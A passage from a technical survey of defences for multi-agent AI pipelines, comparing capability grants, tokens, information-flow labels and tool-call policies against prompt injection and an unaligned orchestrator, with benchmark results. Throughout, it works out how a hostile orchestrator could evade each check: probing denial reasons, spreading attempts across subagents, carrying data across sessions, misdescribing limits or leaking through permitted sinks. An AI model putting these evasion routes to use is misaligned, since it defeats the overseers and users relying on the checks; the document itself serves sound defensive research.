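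An orchestrator can also learn the pipeline's rules, since it works under them every day and can spread its attempts over many tasks. Someone who plants text in a web page has to guess at the rules and may never find out what happened. Tran-Truong and colleagues' monitor gives a precise reason for each denial, and they suggest passing these reasons to the planner so that it can correct itself, which would also help a hostile planner find gaps in the rules. Millstone and colleagues' system returns only a generic failure, but their threat model excludes attempts to infer the rules by probing. Even in their tests, one run extracted protected information from the number of rows left after filtering.

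Finally, an attacker outside the pipeline has limited control over which agent reads the planted text and how information about it reaches the other agents. The orchestrator controls both and, as in plan B, can keep every request within the rules.

These differences affect some defences much more than others:

| Defence | What it assumes about the orchestrator | If the orchestrator is unaligned |
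|---|---|---|
| Screening outside content for instructions | It is honest until hostile content arrives | There may be nothing to find |
| Fixing the plan before reading outside content | Its first plan serves the user | The plan itself may be harmful |
| Having the orchestrator check subagents' reports | It wants to catch false ones | The check is worthless |
| Hiding or verifying subagents' labels | It chooses badly only when misled | It can choose the most compliant subagent |
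| Consulting more subagents | It will act on a good objection | It can ignore the objection |
| Rules at the tool boundary | Nothing, for forbidden calls | Forbidden calls still fail, but permitted calls can serve a harmful plan |
| Narrowing rights from a root grant | It does not write the root grant or the data labels | The limit holds only if trusted software writes both |

Where a company puts its checks therefore matters as much as what they check. Trail of Bits recommends treating every agent as possibly compromised and building security into the "orchestration layer", meaning fixed workflow software. If a developer instead implements this advice as instructions to the orchestrator agent, the instructions give some protection against planted text but none against the orchestrator itself.

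## Tests of attenuated capabilities for subagents

Tran-Truong and colleagues built DelegateGuard, which is fixed software of the kind Trail of Bits recommends. It keeps a record, outside the models, of every agent's rights and checks each proposed action against that record. They designed it to defend against injected content, but its rules apply equally to an unaligned orchestrator, so much of their evidence applies there too.

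### What a grant contains

A grant in DelegateGuard has seven parts:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

A capability is an unforgeable identifier for one grant, stored with a link to its parent. The grant's holder h is the agent that may use it, and its purpose p is a path, such as "supplier-review/format". L is the set of data labels the holder may move, O is the set of operations it may perform, and S is the set of sinks it may send data to. The number d is the maximum number of further delegation levels, and r records whether the grant has been revoked.

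The monitor permits an action only if six conditions hold. The agent proposing the action must hold the grant. The action's purpose must match the grant's purpose or lie beneath it in the path. The operation must be in O, every label on the data must be in L, and the sink must be in S. The grant and all the grants above it must still be active.

A holder whose d is above zero can create a child grant G′ for another agent, provided that

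p′ ⪯ p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S and d′ < d

where p′ ⪯ p means that the child's purpose is the same as the parent's or lies beneath it. Revoking a grant cancels every grant below it too. This matters because many frameworks put subtasks in a queue, and a subagent may start its part after the user has cancelled the whole task.

The root grant comes from a trusted program called the adapter, which in the prototype fills in a template for each type of task. In a real deployment, the adapter would combine the user's confirmation with company policy. The labels come from connectors, the software that links the pipeline to each data source.

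### Grants for the supplier review

For the supplier review, the adapter could write the root grant in the first column below, and the orchestrator could derive the other three from it. The workspace is an internal area where the agents leave text for each other.

| | Orchestrator (root grant) | Reader | Formatter | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | supplier-review | supplier-review/read | supplier-review/format | supplier-review/publish |
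| Labels | contract | contract | contract | contract |
| Operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | read | transform | transmit |
| Sinks | workspace, portal | workspace | workspace | portal |
| Remaining depth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revoked | No | No | No | No |

In plan A the orchestrator has the reader open payroll, and in plan B it has the publisher post a summary with confidential prices in it. The monitor would check them as follows:

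| Condition | Plan A: reader opens payroll | Plan B: reader opens contracts | Plan B: formatter writes dates and prices | Plan B: publisher posts the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is the holder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose fits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operation is in the grant | Yes (read) | Yes (read) | Yes (transform) | Yes (transmit) |
| Labels are in the grant | **No (payroll)** | Yes (contract) | Yes (contract) | Yes (contract) |
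| Sink is in the grant | Yes (workspace) | Yes (workspace) | Yes (workspace) | Yes (portal) |
| All grants above are active | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Denied | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Plan A fails on one line. The orchestrator could then try to create a second reader whose grant includes the payroll label, but the monitor would refuse this too, because the orchestrator's own grant lacks it. Plan B meets every condition.

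An unaligned orchestrator has no reason to divide its rights as narrowly as the first table does. It could give each subagent all of its own labels, operations and sinks, and the monitor would accept this because it only requires d to fall. The narrow grants in the last three columns protect the company from a hijacked formatter, but only the root grant limits the orchestrator. Muruaga's Bounded Agents system is stricter. Its infrastructure computes each subagent's rights as the overlap between the orchestrator's rights and a fixed set for the subagent's role, so the publisher could not receive the right to read contracts, though the orchestrator could still use the reader and then the publisher.

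Plan B also benefits because a grant lets any of its labels go to any of its sinks. Suppose the company labels prices and delivery dates separately. A root grant with both labels and both sinks, the workspace and the portal, would then allow prices to go to the portal. The adapter could instead write two root grants, one that lets both labels go to the workspace and one that lets only dates go to the portal. An action has to satisfy a single grant, and neither of these would allow prices to go to the portal. Tran-Truong and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it works only if the finished summary carries the right labels, which is difficult to ensure once a language model has read the whole contract.

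Plan A can work again if the labels are wrong. In the toughest tests of DelegateGuard, the monitor used whatever labels the agent declared for its own data. An agent that declares no labels passes the label check under every grant, since the empty set is a subset of any set. Under the design, connectors should supply the labels. This is essential against an unaligned orchestrator, which could otherwise have the reader declare the payroll file as a contract.

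### How DelegateGuard performed

In their basic test, Tran-Truong and colleagues combined five office workflows, such as sorting email and reviewing code, with three places to hide hostile text and three violations: sending data to an outside destination, widening a grant, and acting after revocation. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 violations and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. The researchers acknowledge that this result was guaranteed by construction, because each violation broke one of the monitor's rules. The test confirms that the code follows the rules, as does a run over 517,401 Enron emails in which the monitor never read the messages' content.

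They then put two small open models in the subagent's place. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor blocked it every time. Larger models with more safety training would probably propose it less often. This test was no harder for the monitor than the first.

In a longer test, Qwen2.5-7B agents exchanged messages over several turns and could revise their plans after a denial. In one email attack, the monitor blocked the model from sending data to an outside address, then blocked it again when it proposed the same address a second time. Without restrictions, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked data (0.844). With DelegateGuard, 9 of 45 did (0.20), and all 45 unattacked runs still completed their task.

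All nine leaks were in code review, where the legitimate output is a comment that outsiders can read. Each workflow had nine attacked runs, so DelegateGuard stopped none of the attacks on code review and all of those on the other four workflows. Proposition 1 describes this limit. The supplier review also ends at a sink that outsiders can see, so code review is a better guide than the other workflows to how DelegateGuard would perform there.

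Tran-Truong and colleagues also designed 26 attacks, most of which used only rights the agent already had. In some, the agent omitted labels or passed a secret to another agent through shared memory. They separately ran whole workflows with scripted agents. The table compares DelegateGuard with an allowlist, which checks only whether the sink is on a list, and with an output monitor, which reads the text.

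| Defence | Designed attacks that leaked | Legitimate actions blocked | Attacked workflows that leaked | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 26 | 0 of 5 | 73% | 100% |
| Allowlist | 3 of 26 | 0 of 5 | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | 0 of 26 | 4 of 5 | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 3 of 26 | 0 of 5 | 20% | 100% |

By these measures, DelegateGuard was no better than the allowlist, which leaked in the same three cases. The output monitor's task was easy because it only had to find a known marker that the researchers had put in each secret.

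DelegateGuard's advantage over the allowlist came from ten other cases, all of which it blocked while the allowlist blocked none. In five, a subagent tried to finish its job after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, a subagent tried to send the wrong data to a permitted sink. The second group is more relevant to plan A, which also involves data outside the task, but blocking those cases depends on correct labels. A company that only wants to keep data away from unapproved addresses could get most of the benefit from an allowlist.

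Finally, the researchers changed the root grant and kept the monitor the same. With a minimal grant, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. When they added one outside sink "for convenience", 30 succeeded, and the monitor stopped only the 15 that came after a revocation. Most other mistakes in the grant made no difference or blocked legitimate work. An unaligned orchestrator that could write its own root grant would deliberately add the kind of sink that an honest administrator might add by accident.

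### AgentCap's short-lived tokens

DelegateGuard gives an agent a grant that lasts until someone revokes it. AgentCap instead issues a signed token for each approved request (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026, *AGENTCAP*). In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A gateway in front of the tools checks the token again before passing the call on.

To get a token, an agent names the tool, its arguments and a purpose. The policy engine, a program outside the model, then checks seven things:

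- The system has not locked the agent out for earlier misconduct.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have support in trusted information.
- The policy allows that purpose for that tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already has any tokens that the policy requires first.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

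DelegateGuard has no equivalent of the check on arguments. If a document contains an instruction to pay a stranger, the purpose "pay a bill" may be acceptable, but the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, so the engine blocks the payment. The same check could stop plan A if the policy covered file names, because the user never mentioned payroll. That depends on what counts as trusted, which in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tests was the user's task. If a pipeline also trusted the orchestrator's messages to subagents, the orchestrator could supply the file name and the check would pass.

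The purpose check is weaker because the model declares the purpose itself. If one policy covers all the reader's jobs, an orchestrator could tell the reader to declare a payroll purpose. A separate policy for supplier reviews, with no payroll tool in its catalogue, would be safer.

Agents can also pass AgentCap tokens to other agents, but the rule is less flexible than DelegateGuard's. The child token has the same action and resource as its parent, and only its lifetime, number of calls and remaining depth can shrink. An orchestrator with a token for the contracts folder could not narrow it to a single contract, which a macaroon would allow.

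Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on a similar benchmark, InjecAgent. The attack figures are shares of attacked cases.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Change in success on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −3.9 points |
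| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% | −2.0 points |

These results are good and the drawbacks modest, although each result comes from a single run. With GPT-4o, three kinds of attack still worked. Some sought only a misleading answer, which involves no tool call. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, and others took a value from an unlabelled field. GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies, so its zeros do not show that these gaps had closed. A hostile orchestrator could look for the gaps deliberately, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave adaptive attackers for future work.

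The benchmark results also reveal little about delegation. The evidence for that part of the design comes from smaller scripted scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated rights or reuse them in an unrelated session.

The trust score is meant to catch an agent that probes for gaps. It starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% after each denied or abnormal call, to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. With the default thresholds, the agent loses its right to change anything after the second failure and all its rights after the third. But each agent has its own score, so if a failed request lowers only the score of the subagent that made it, the orchestrator could spread its attempts over many subagents.

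### Proving who is acting

Other systems mainly identify which agent is making a request and for whom. This helps against impersonation and makes it easier to trace responsibility afterwards, but a correctly identified subagent can still do the wrong thing.

In *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), users register their agents with a central service called the Provider. The user writes a contact policy for each agent, listing which other agents may contact it and how often they may request access. To contact another agent, an agent gets a one-time key from the Provider and uses it to obtain an access token from that other agent. The token works only for that pair of agents and expires after a set time or number of requests.

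Syros and colleagues implemented eight kinds of attacker. SAGA stopped seven of them, including one that presented another agent's token and one that tried to register copies of itself. The eighth had a valid token, and SAGA let it communicate until the token expired. SAGA added only 0.165 seconds to tasks in which the models alone took at least 27 seconds.

An unaligned orchestrator is like the eighth attacker. The reader's contact policy has to allow the orchestrator to contact it, or the supplier review could not happen. The token then limits how many requests the orchestrator can send but not what it requests, so plan A works. A company could get more protection from SAGA by registering a separate reader for payroll and leaving this orchestrator off that reader's contact list. The orchestrator would then need another agent to pass its request along.

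*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme based on OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard. One token identifies the user, a second describes the agent, and the user signs a third, the delegation token, to authorise that agent to act for them. Because many agents now impersonate their users, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a similar approach, in which an access token names both the user and the agent.

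The delegation token can optionally limit what the agent may do. Without limits, it proves only that the orchestrator acts for, say, the finance director, who is allowed to see payroll. If the token limits the agent to the contracts folder and the document service enforces that limit, plan A fails. South and colleagues favour exact limits on resources over instructions in plain language, because ordinary software can enforce them even if the model misbehaves. They suggest that a language model could turn the user's wishes into formal rules for the user to check.

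South and colleagues' proposal for passing limits between agents is less reassuring. In their example, a project management agent sends an accounting agent a request and a description of what the user has authorised. The accounting agent replies with its formal interpretation, which either the user or the project management agent approves. In a pipeline, the orchestrator has the project management agent's role, so an unaligned orchestrator could misdescribe the limits and then approve the resulting interpretation. South and colleagues report no tests of the scheme.

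Established standards divide in much the same way. *Delegation Without Trust* compares nine of them and finds that none meets all eight of its requirements. Mutual TLS and DPoP, for example, tie a token to its rightful holder but don't narrow what it permits. Macaroons narrow permissions at every step but only partly tie a token to its holder. The paper, from the security vendor VotalAI, combines both functions in a small program that checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised subagent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. The simulation used no live model, and the 1.5 is just the average size of the task each subagent received.

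Tying tokens to their holders does little against an unaligned orchestrator, because the orchestrator can tell the reader subagent to use its own token and so doesn't need to steal it.

### Who writes the first grant

Muruaga's threat model includes a compromised orchestrator, but *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) goes further and assumes that the planner and all its subagents may be hostile. Before work starts, the user signs a list of the exact effects the agents may cause, such as one reimbursement email with a fixed sender, recipient and attachment. Trusted software shows the user every field that matters, then compares the actual request with the signed list just before the outside service carries it out.

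When the proposing agent was fully compromised, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and admitted all 44 matching legitimate requests. But the strictest setting lowered success on ordinary tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. A looser setting completed nine or ten more ordinary tasks in a separate comparison, and the researchers saw no unsafe effects in any of its 864 runs.

The table compares the systems on the assumption that every action goes through their checks.

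| System | Who writes the first grant | What an unaligned orchestrator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| DelegateGuard | The trusted adapter | Send any permitted label to any permitted sink |
| AgentCap | The developer, in a policy for the application | Declare any approved purpose and choose any unprotected argument |
| SAGA | The owner of each agent, in its contact policy | Give any instruction to an agent it may contact |
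| Authenticated delegation | The user, perhaps from a model's draft | Use whatever the token leaves open, and misdescribe the limits to other agents |
| AID-Guard | The user, who signs a list of effects | Draft a misleading list for the user to sign |

AID-Guard comes closest to stopping plan B. If the signed list had to include the exact text for the portal, the user would see the prices before anyone else. But the user would still have to notice them, and a model may draft the list. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people stop reading approval requests because they receive too many. A company that requires a human signature for every effect may run into this quickly.

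The orchestrator must also be unable to tamper with the software that stores the grants. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes attacks in which a compromised SAGA Provider issues extra keys to agents that should not have them, or registers users without checking that they are real people. Requiring several copies of the Provider to agree on each decision gave the strongest protection, but it cut capacity for the most common type of request to about 1% of the original. Monitoring the Provider's logs preserved about 95% of capacity and sending it test requests about 85%, but these methods detect attacks instead of preventing them. An orchestrator with administrator access to the company's servers could carry out similar attacks on any system in the table.

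### Combining subagents' grants

Subagents whose grants come from the same DelegateGuard root gain nothing beyond that root by working together. Each child's labels are a subset of the root's, so

L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ ⊆ L

and the same is true of operations and sinks. Plan B needs nothing beyond the root.

The guarantee no longer holds if a subagent also has rights from another source, such as a publisher that keeps a standing grant from the marketing department. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a test for such cases. The test flags agents that can influence each other and whose separately authorised rights are risky in combination, even if no current workflow connects them. Like Spera's closure, it can raise false alarms.

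Numerical limits need separate treatment because, unlike sets of labels, they add up across subagents. AgentCap requires that a child token allow no more calls than its parent. If an orchestrator may make one payment and gives that right to five subagents, each child obeys the rule, but together they could make five payments unless the gateway also counts their calls against the parent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for agent platforms, states the missing rule that the combined budgets of all children working at the same time must fit within the parent's remaining budget.

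AgentCap and Muruaga's system also ban certain combinations of capabilities. AgentCap's ban applies to capabilities held at the same time, but its tokens can expire within seconds. An orchestrator might have the reader open a file, wait for the reader's token to expire, and then have the publisher request its own token while the text is still in the workspace. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not say whether an expired token still counts toward the ban.

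Muruaga's system avoids this problem by keeping a history of all the agents' actions in a session. Its weak point is the list of banned pairs. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list used for InjecAgent, the success rate of data theft rose from zero to 39.9%. The system can also lift a ban when the declared purpose of the session explicitly includes both actions, but an exception that allowed the honest supplier review would also allow plan B.

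The history also resets with each session. Muruaga tested an attack that read data in one session and sent it in another, and the system let it through, as its design implies. Under the threat model, an attacker cannot work across sessions. This assumption is reasonable for text hidden in a web page, but an orchestrator that works for the company every day could save the contract prices on Monday and post them on Tuesday. Muruaga leaves tracking across sessions to future work.

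## Tests of data-flow tracking and tool-call policies

Information-flow control closes the gap that Muruaga's system leaves between sessions, because it attaches the restriction to the data. If the prices carry a label listing who may read them, and the workspace keeps that label with the text saved on Monday, the publisher's request on Tuesday fails. CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS apply this idea to agents. Progent and MiniScope instead restrict which tool calls an agent can make, without labelling the data.

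### AgentDojo

Researchers tested most of these systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging tool Slack. Each attack case pairs one of 97 ordinary tasks, such as summarising unread email for a team leader, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's instruction is in an email, file or web page that the agent reads during the task. A program then checks whether the attack worked by inspecting the simulated accounts, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The original release had 629 attack cases, and more recent tests use over 900.

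The user is honest in all of these cases, and so is the planner until it reads the hostile text. The results are therefore more likely to apply to an unaligned orchestrator when a defence blocks particular tool calls than when it protects the plan, as with the hijacked pipelines.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. It divides an agent between two language models, with ordinary software in between. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds formal verification on top of CaMeL, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) both describe the design:

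1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out which tools to call and how data passes between them. This model never sees what the tools return.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result as a variable, with tags that record where the value came from and who may read it.
3. When the program needs something from free text, such as a date in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. The answer becomes another tagged variable.
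4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the inputs against a policy. A policy can, for example, refuse to email private data to anyone who is not among its permitted readers.

Hidden instructions in an email can make the quarantined model return a wrong date. If the program tests that date, the instructions can also influence which branch runs. They cannot add a tool call that the program does not contain.

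According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *The Framing Gap* (2026) notes that CaMeL loses substantially more task performance when the right steps depend on what the agent finds. That paper's own test covered only the split between the two models, on a small Llama model. None of the 210 attacked runs leaked the secret, and nine of ten clean runs succeeded, but the plan in those runs never depended on the page's content.

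In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) put CaMeL inside every agent of a pipeline and found that this does not protect the pipeline as a whole. In their example, a user asks the pipeline to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the applicant database contains a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator both handle the database text as a variable that their planners never read. But the orchestrator's program pastes the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its message to a notification agent. That agent treats the message as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the instruction and adds a step to its program that sends the email.

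Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any pipeline of two or more such agents is vulnerable to it if any tool returns untrusted data. Their successor system, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of variables that it does not. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their tags when passed between agents.

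The test used AgentDojo, with the tools in each environment divided among two to four subagents and an orchestrator added. The table gives the share of 949 attacked tasks in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
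| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Boundary laundering accounted for every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents, but it was rare, and ordinary CaMeL provided most of the protection. The last row shows that these attacks are too weak to test the best models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't mean the models are immune, because in a large public competition, attackers who adapted their wording succeeded against every leading model.

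In tests on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for an orchestrator and four subagents, putting CaMeL in each agent cut task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two models. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In some runs, a subagent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for similar ones, and the orchestrator's program continued anyway.

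Peters-Gill and colleagues also rebuilt the OMNI-LEAK pipeline, in which text planted in a public table led a database agent to fetch social security numbers. With CaMeL in each agent, the pipeline did not leak in any of five trials. This is weak evidence that CaMeL stops the attack, because even the leakiest of the original pipelines leaked only about once in seven queries. A better reason to think it does is that the database agent's planner never reads the planted text.

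### A hostile author for the program

CaMeL depends on an honest privileged model. Its central guarantee is that the agent follows the program, but an unaligned orchestrator in the privileged model's place would write that program. In plan A, the program would have the reader open payroll, and the interpreter would carry this out. Multi-CaMeL has the same weakness because each subagent treats the orchestrator as its user. The interpreter ensures that the orchestrator's instruction contains no tool output, but it cannot check whether the instruction serves the real user.

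The checks on values still apply as long as someone other than the orchestrator writes the policies and labels. Hiding the data from the orchestrator also helps. If it has never seen the prices, it cannot type them into its program as ordinary text, so it has to pass them as variables, which keep their tags.

None of the multi-CaMeL results measure this protection, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran every agent without policies on values. They also report a finding from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency that runs through a branch in the program, so a variable may keep its trusted label even though its value reveals the result of an untrusted test. An honest planner might write such a branch by accident, or a hostile one could write it deliberately, perhaps by setting a harmless-looking value according to whether a price is above some amount. *Operationalizing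 CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a simpler language that is easier to analyse. Each tool also needs a policy, and *SPA* (2026) points out that the guarantees of systems with such detailed policies depend on every policy being correct and complete.

### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, does not require the whole plan in advance. The planner chooses one step at a time, and the software around it keeps two labels on every piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label can list its permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both may read the result:

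readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

FIDES gives a language model's output the combined label of everything in the model's context. For example, if the context contains one document that Ann, Bob and Carol may read and another that Bob, Carol and Dan may read, only Bob and Carol may read the output.

The software can then enforce two rules before a tool call. A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, goes ahead only if the request and its inputs are trusted. Data goes out through a channel only if everyone who can see the channel may read the data. If R is the set of people who can see the channel and S the set of permitted readers, the second rule is

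R ⊆ S

On their own, these rules would stop most agents from working, because one untrusted email would taint everything the planner did afterwards. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. It can also read the variable itself, but everything it does afterwards takes on the variable's label.

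Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with a basic planner that reads everything. The success rates below are for tasks without attacks, averaged across the four environments. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly, including some it counted as successful attacks even though the software had blocked the call.

| Planner | Rules enforced? | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
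|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 152 | 84.3% |
| Basic | Yes | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 50.0% |

With the rules switched on, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, according to the paper's summary. But its completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than an undefended agent's. Some of that loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. A stronger model, o1, did better, and with the rules on, FIDES running o1 finished 16% more tasks than the basic planner.

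FIDES assumes that the user and the model are honest. It treats the user's messages as trusted and public, but in a pipeline the orchestrator's messages usually take the place of the user's. If the orchestrator has read the prices and copies them into a subtask, they reach the subagent labeled as public. To prevent this, the software would have to label each message according to what the orchestrator had already read. The formal guarantee also covers only direct data flows. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn a little about the secrets that influenced those calls, and a hostile planner could choose its calls to leak secrets this way.

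### RTBAS and the user's confirmation

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with spreading labels differently. Before the model acts, a screener estimates which parts of the conversation matter for the next step. The screener can be a second language model or a small classifier that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input influences the output. The software combines the labels of the relevant parts and hides any part whose label is stricter than the combined one. If the screener wrongly leaves out a confidential passage, the model cannot see it, so the mistake may spoil the task but should not leak the data.

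When a proposed call breaks the policy, RTBAS stops and prompts the user for confirmation. On AgentDojo, it prevented every attack that violated the policy, and task success under attack fell by less than 2%. In a separate test of accidental leaks, its decisions about which calls could skip confirmation matched those of an ideal labeller on all but one task. The drop in task success is not comparable with that of FIDES, because a user can approve a call under RTBAS that FIDES would block.

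The developers who supply the labels and the user who answers the questions must be honest. The tools must also preserve labels. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that sends private data to its own user and then reads it back through a tool that marks all sent messages as public. Similarly, if a workspace dropped labels overnight, the orchestrator could store Monday's prices there and read them back the next day without their labels.

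### Rules on tool calls

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice, for example. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. In the version from May 2026, a solver, which is a program that can settle logical questions exactly, compares each proposal with the rules in force. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

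A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any rule change that would allow a new call needs approval. The operator can have the software grant or refuse approval automatically, or send the request to a person. This addresses part of a criticism in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026), which warned that hostile text in a tool's output might lead the model to loosen the rules. The model can no longer do so without approval, although the software or person reviewing the request may still approve a harmful change.

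On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept task completion close to the undefended level. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, every expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. The first set of rules alone, with no updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. With a careful human reviewer, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero, and only 6% of updates needed a decision.

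The FIDES, Progent and AgentCap studies all ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo, so their results can be roughly compared. FIDES lowered task success by 34 points, AgentCap lowered it by 3.1 points, and Progent lowered it only slightly. The attack rates are harder to compare, because the studies started from different undefended rates and Shi and colleagues excluded two of the travel attacks. The difference in task success is too large to dismiss, but the systems also enforce different restrictions. FIDES blocks consequential actions that untrusted text has influenced, while Progent, as tested, let such text widen the rules whenever the policy model approved the change.

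Progent depends on an honest request and a sound first policy. The solver has nothing to compare the first policy with, so that policy matters as much as a root grant. Shi and colleagues tested a coordinator with six subagents under a single policy for the whole system, and the policy stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had worked without it. In a pipeline, the protection depends heavily on whose words the policy model reads. If it works from the user's own request for a supplier review, it will probably leave payroll out of the policy, and plan A will fail. Shi and colleagues also offer a separate policy for each subagent. If the policy model wrote these from the orchestrator's messages, the orchestrator would in effect be writing the rules. An organisation can guard against this by setting its own fixed rules, which Progent applies first and the model cannot override.

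MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) sets its policy without relying on a language model. It derives permissions from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish, and ranks a scope as broader if it covers more tools. When an agent submits a plan, an optimisation program finds the smallest set of permissions that covers it, and the user approves or refuses. MiniScope then checks every call and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent. Language models were worse at finding the smallest set of permissions. Commercial models found it in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%.

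The threat model lets an adversary choose the language model, so the guarantee holds even for a hostile planner. However, it guarantees only that every call falls within a permission the user has granted. If contracts and payroll are in the same file service, one permission to read files covers both, and plan A works. Zhu and colleagues leave pipelines of several agents to future work. Their evaluation measured permissions, delay and user effort rather than attack rates. MiniScope added 1–6% to running time, and in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the type of user. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that there may be no single smallest permission, because two scopes can each be enough for a task while neither contains the other. An optimiser then has to choose between them by some other measure.

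*Beyond OAuth* (2026) addresses broad scopes with PAuth, a system that authorises an operation together with its values, such as a payment of a given amount to a given person. PAuth allowed every legitimate AgentDojo task and blocked every hostile call. A permission that named the contract files would stop plan A. But Surapani and colleagues caution that splitting a request into precise permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended. An orchestrator that wrote the request could also make it broader than the user intended.

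Better rules on tool calls still do not stop plan B. A Progent rule can search the text for a pattern, but delivery dates and prices are both numbers, and the rule has no information about where a number came from.

### Plan B with finer labels

FIDES's second rule could stop plan B if the document service labelled each field of a contract separately. Suppose anyone may read the delivery dates, but only staff may read the prices. Outsiders can see the portal, so under the rule the publisher may post only data that anyone may read.

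| Step | Honest review | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Formatter receives | Dates | Dates and prices |
| Permitted readers of the dates | Anyone | Anyone |
| Permitted readers of the prices | – | Staff |
| Permitted readers of the summary | Anyone | Staff |
| Publisher posts to the portal | Allowed | Refused |

The refusal comes when the publisher calls the portal, regardless of how the orchestrator worded its requests or whether any subagent detected anything suspicious. It comes even if the formatter disguised the prices, because the label depends on what the formatter received, not on what it wrote.

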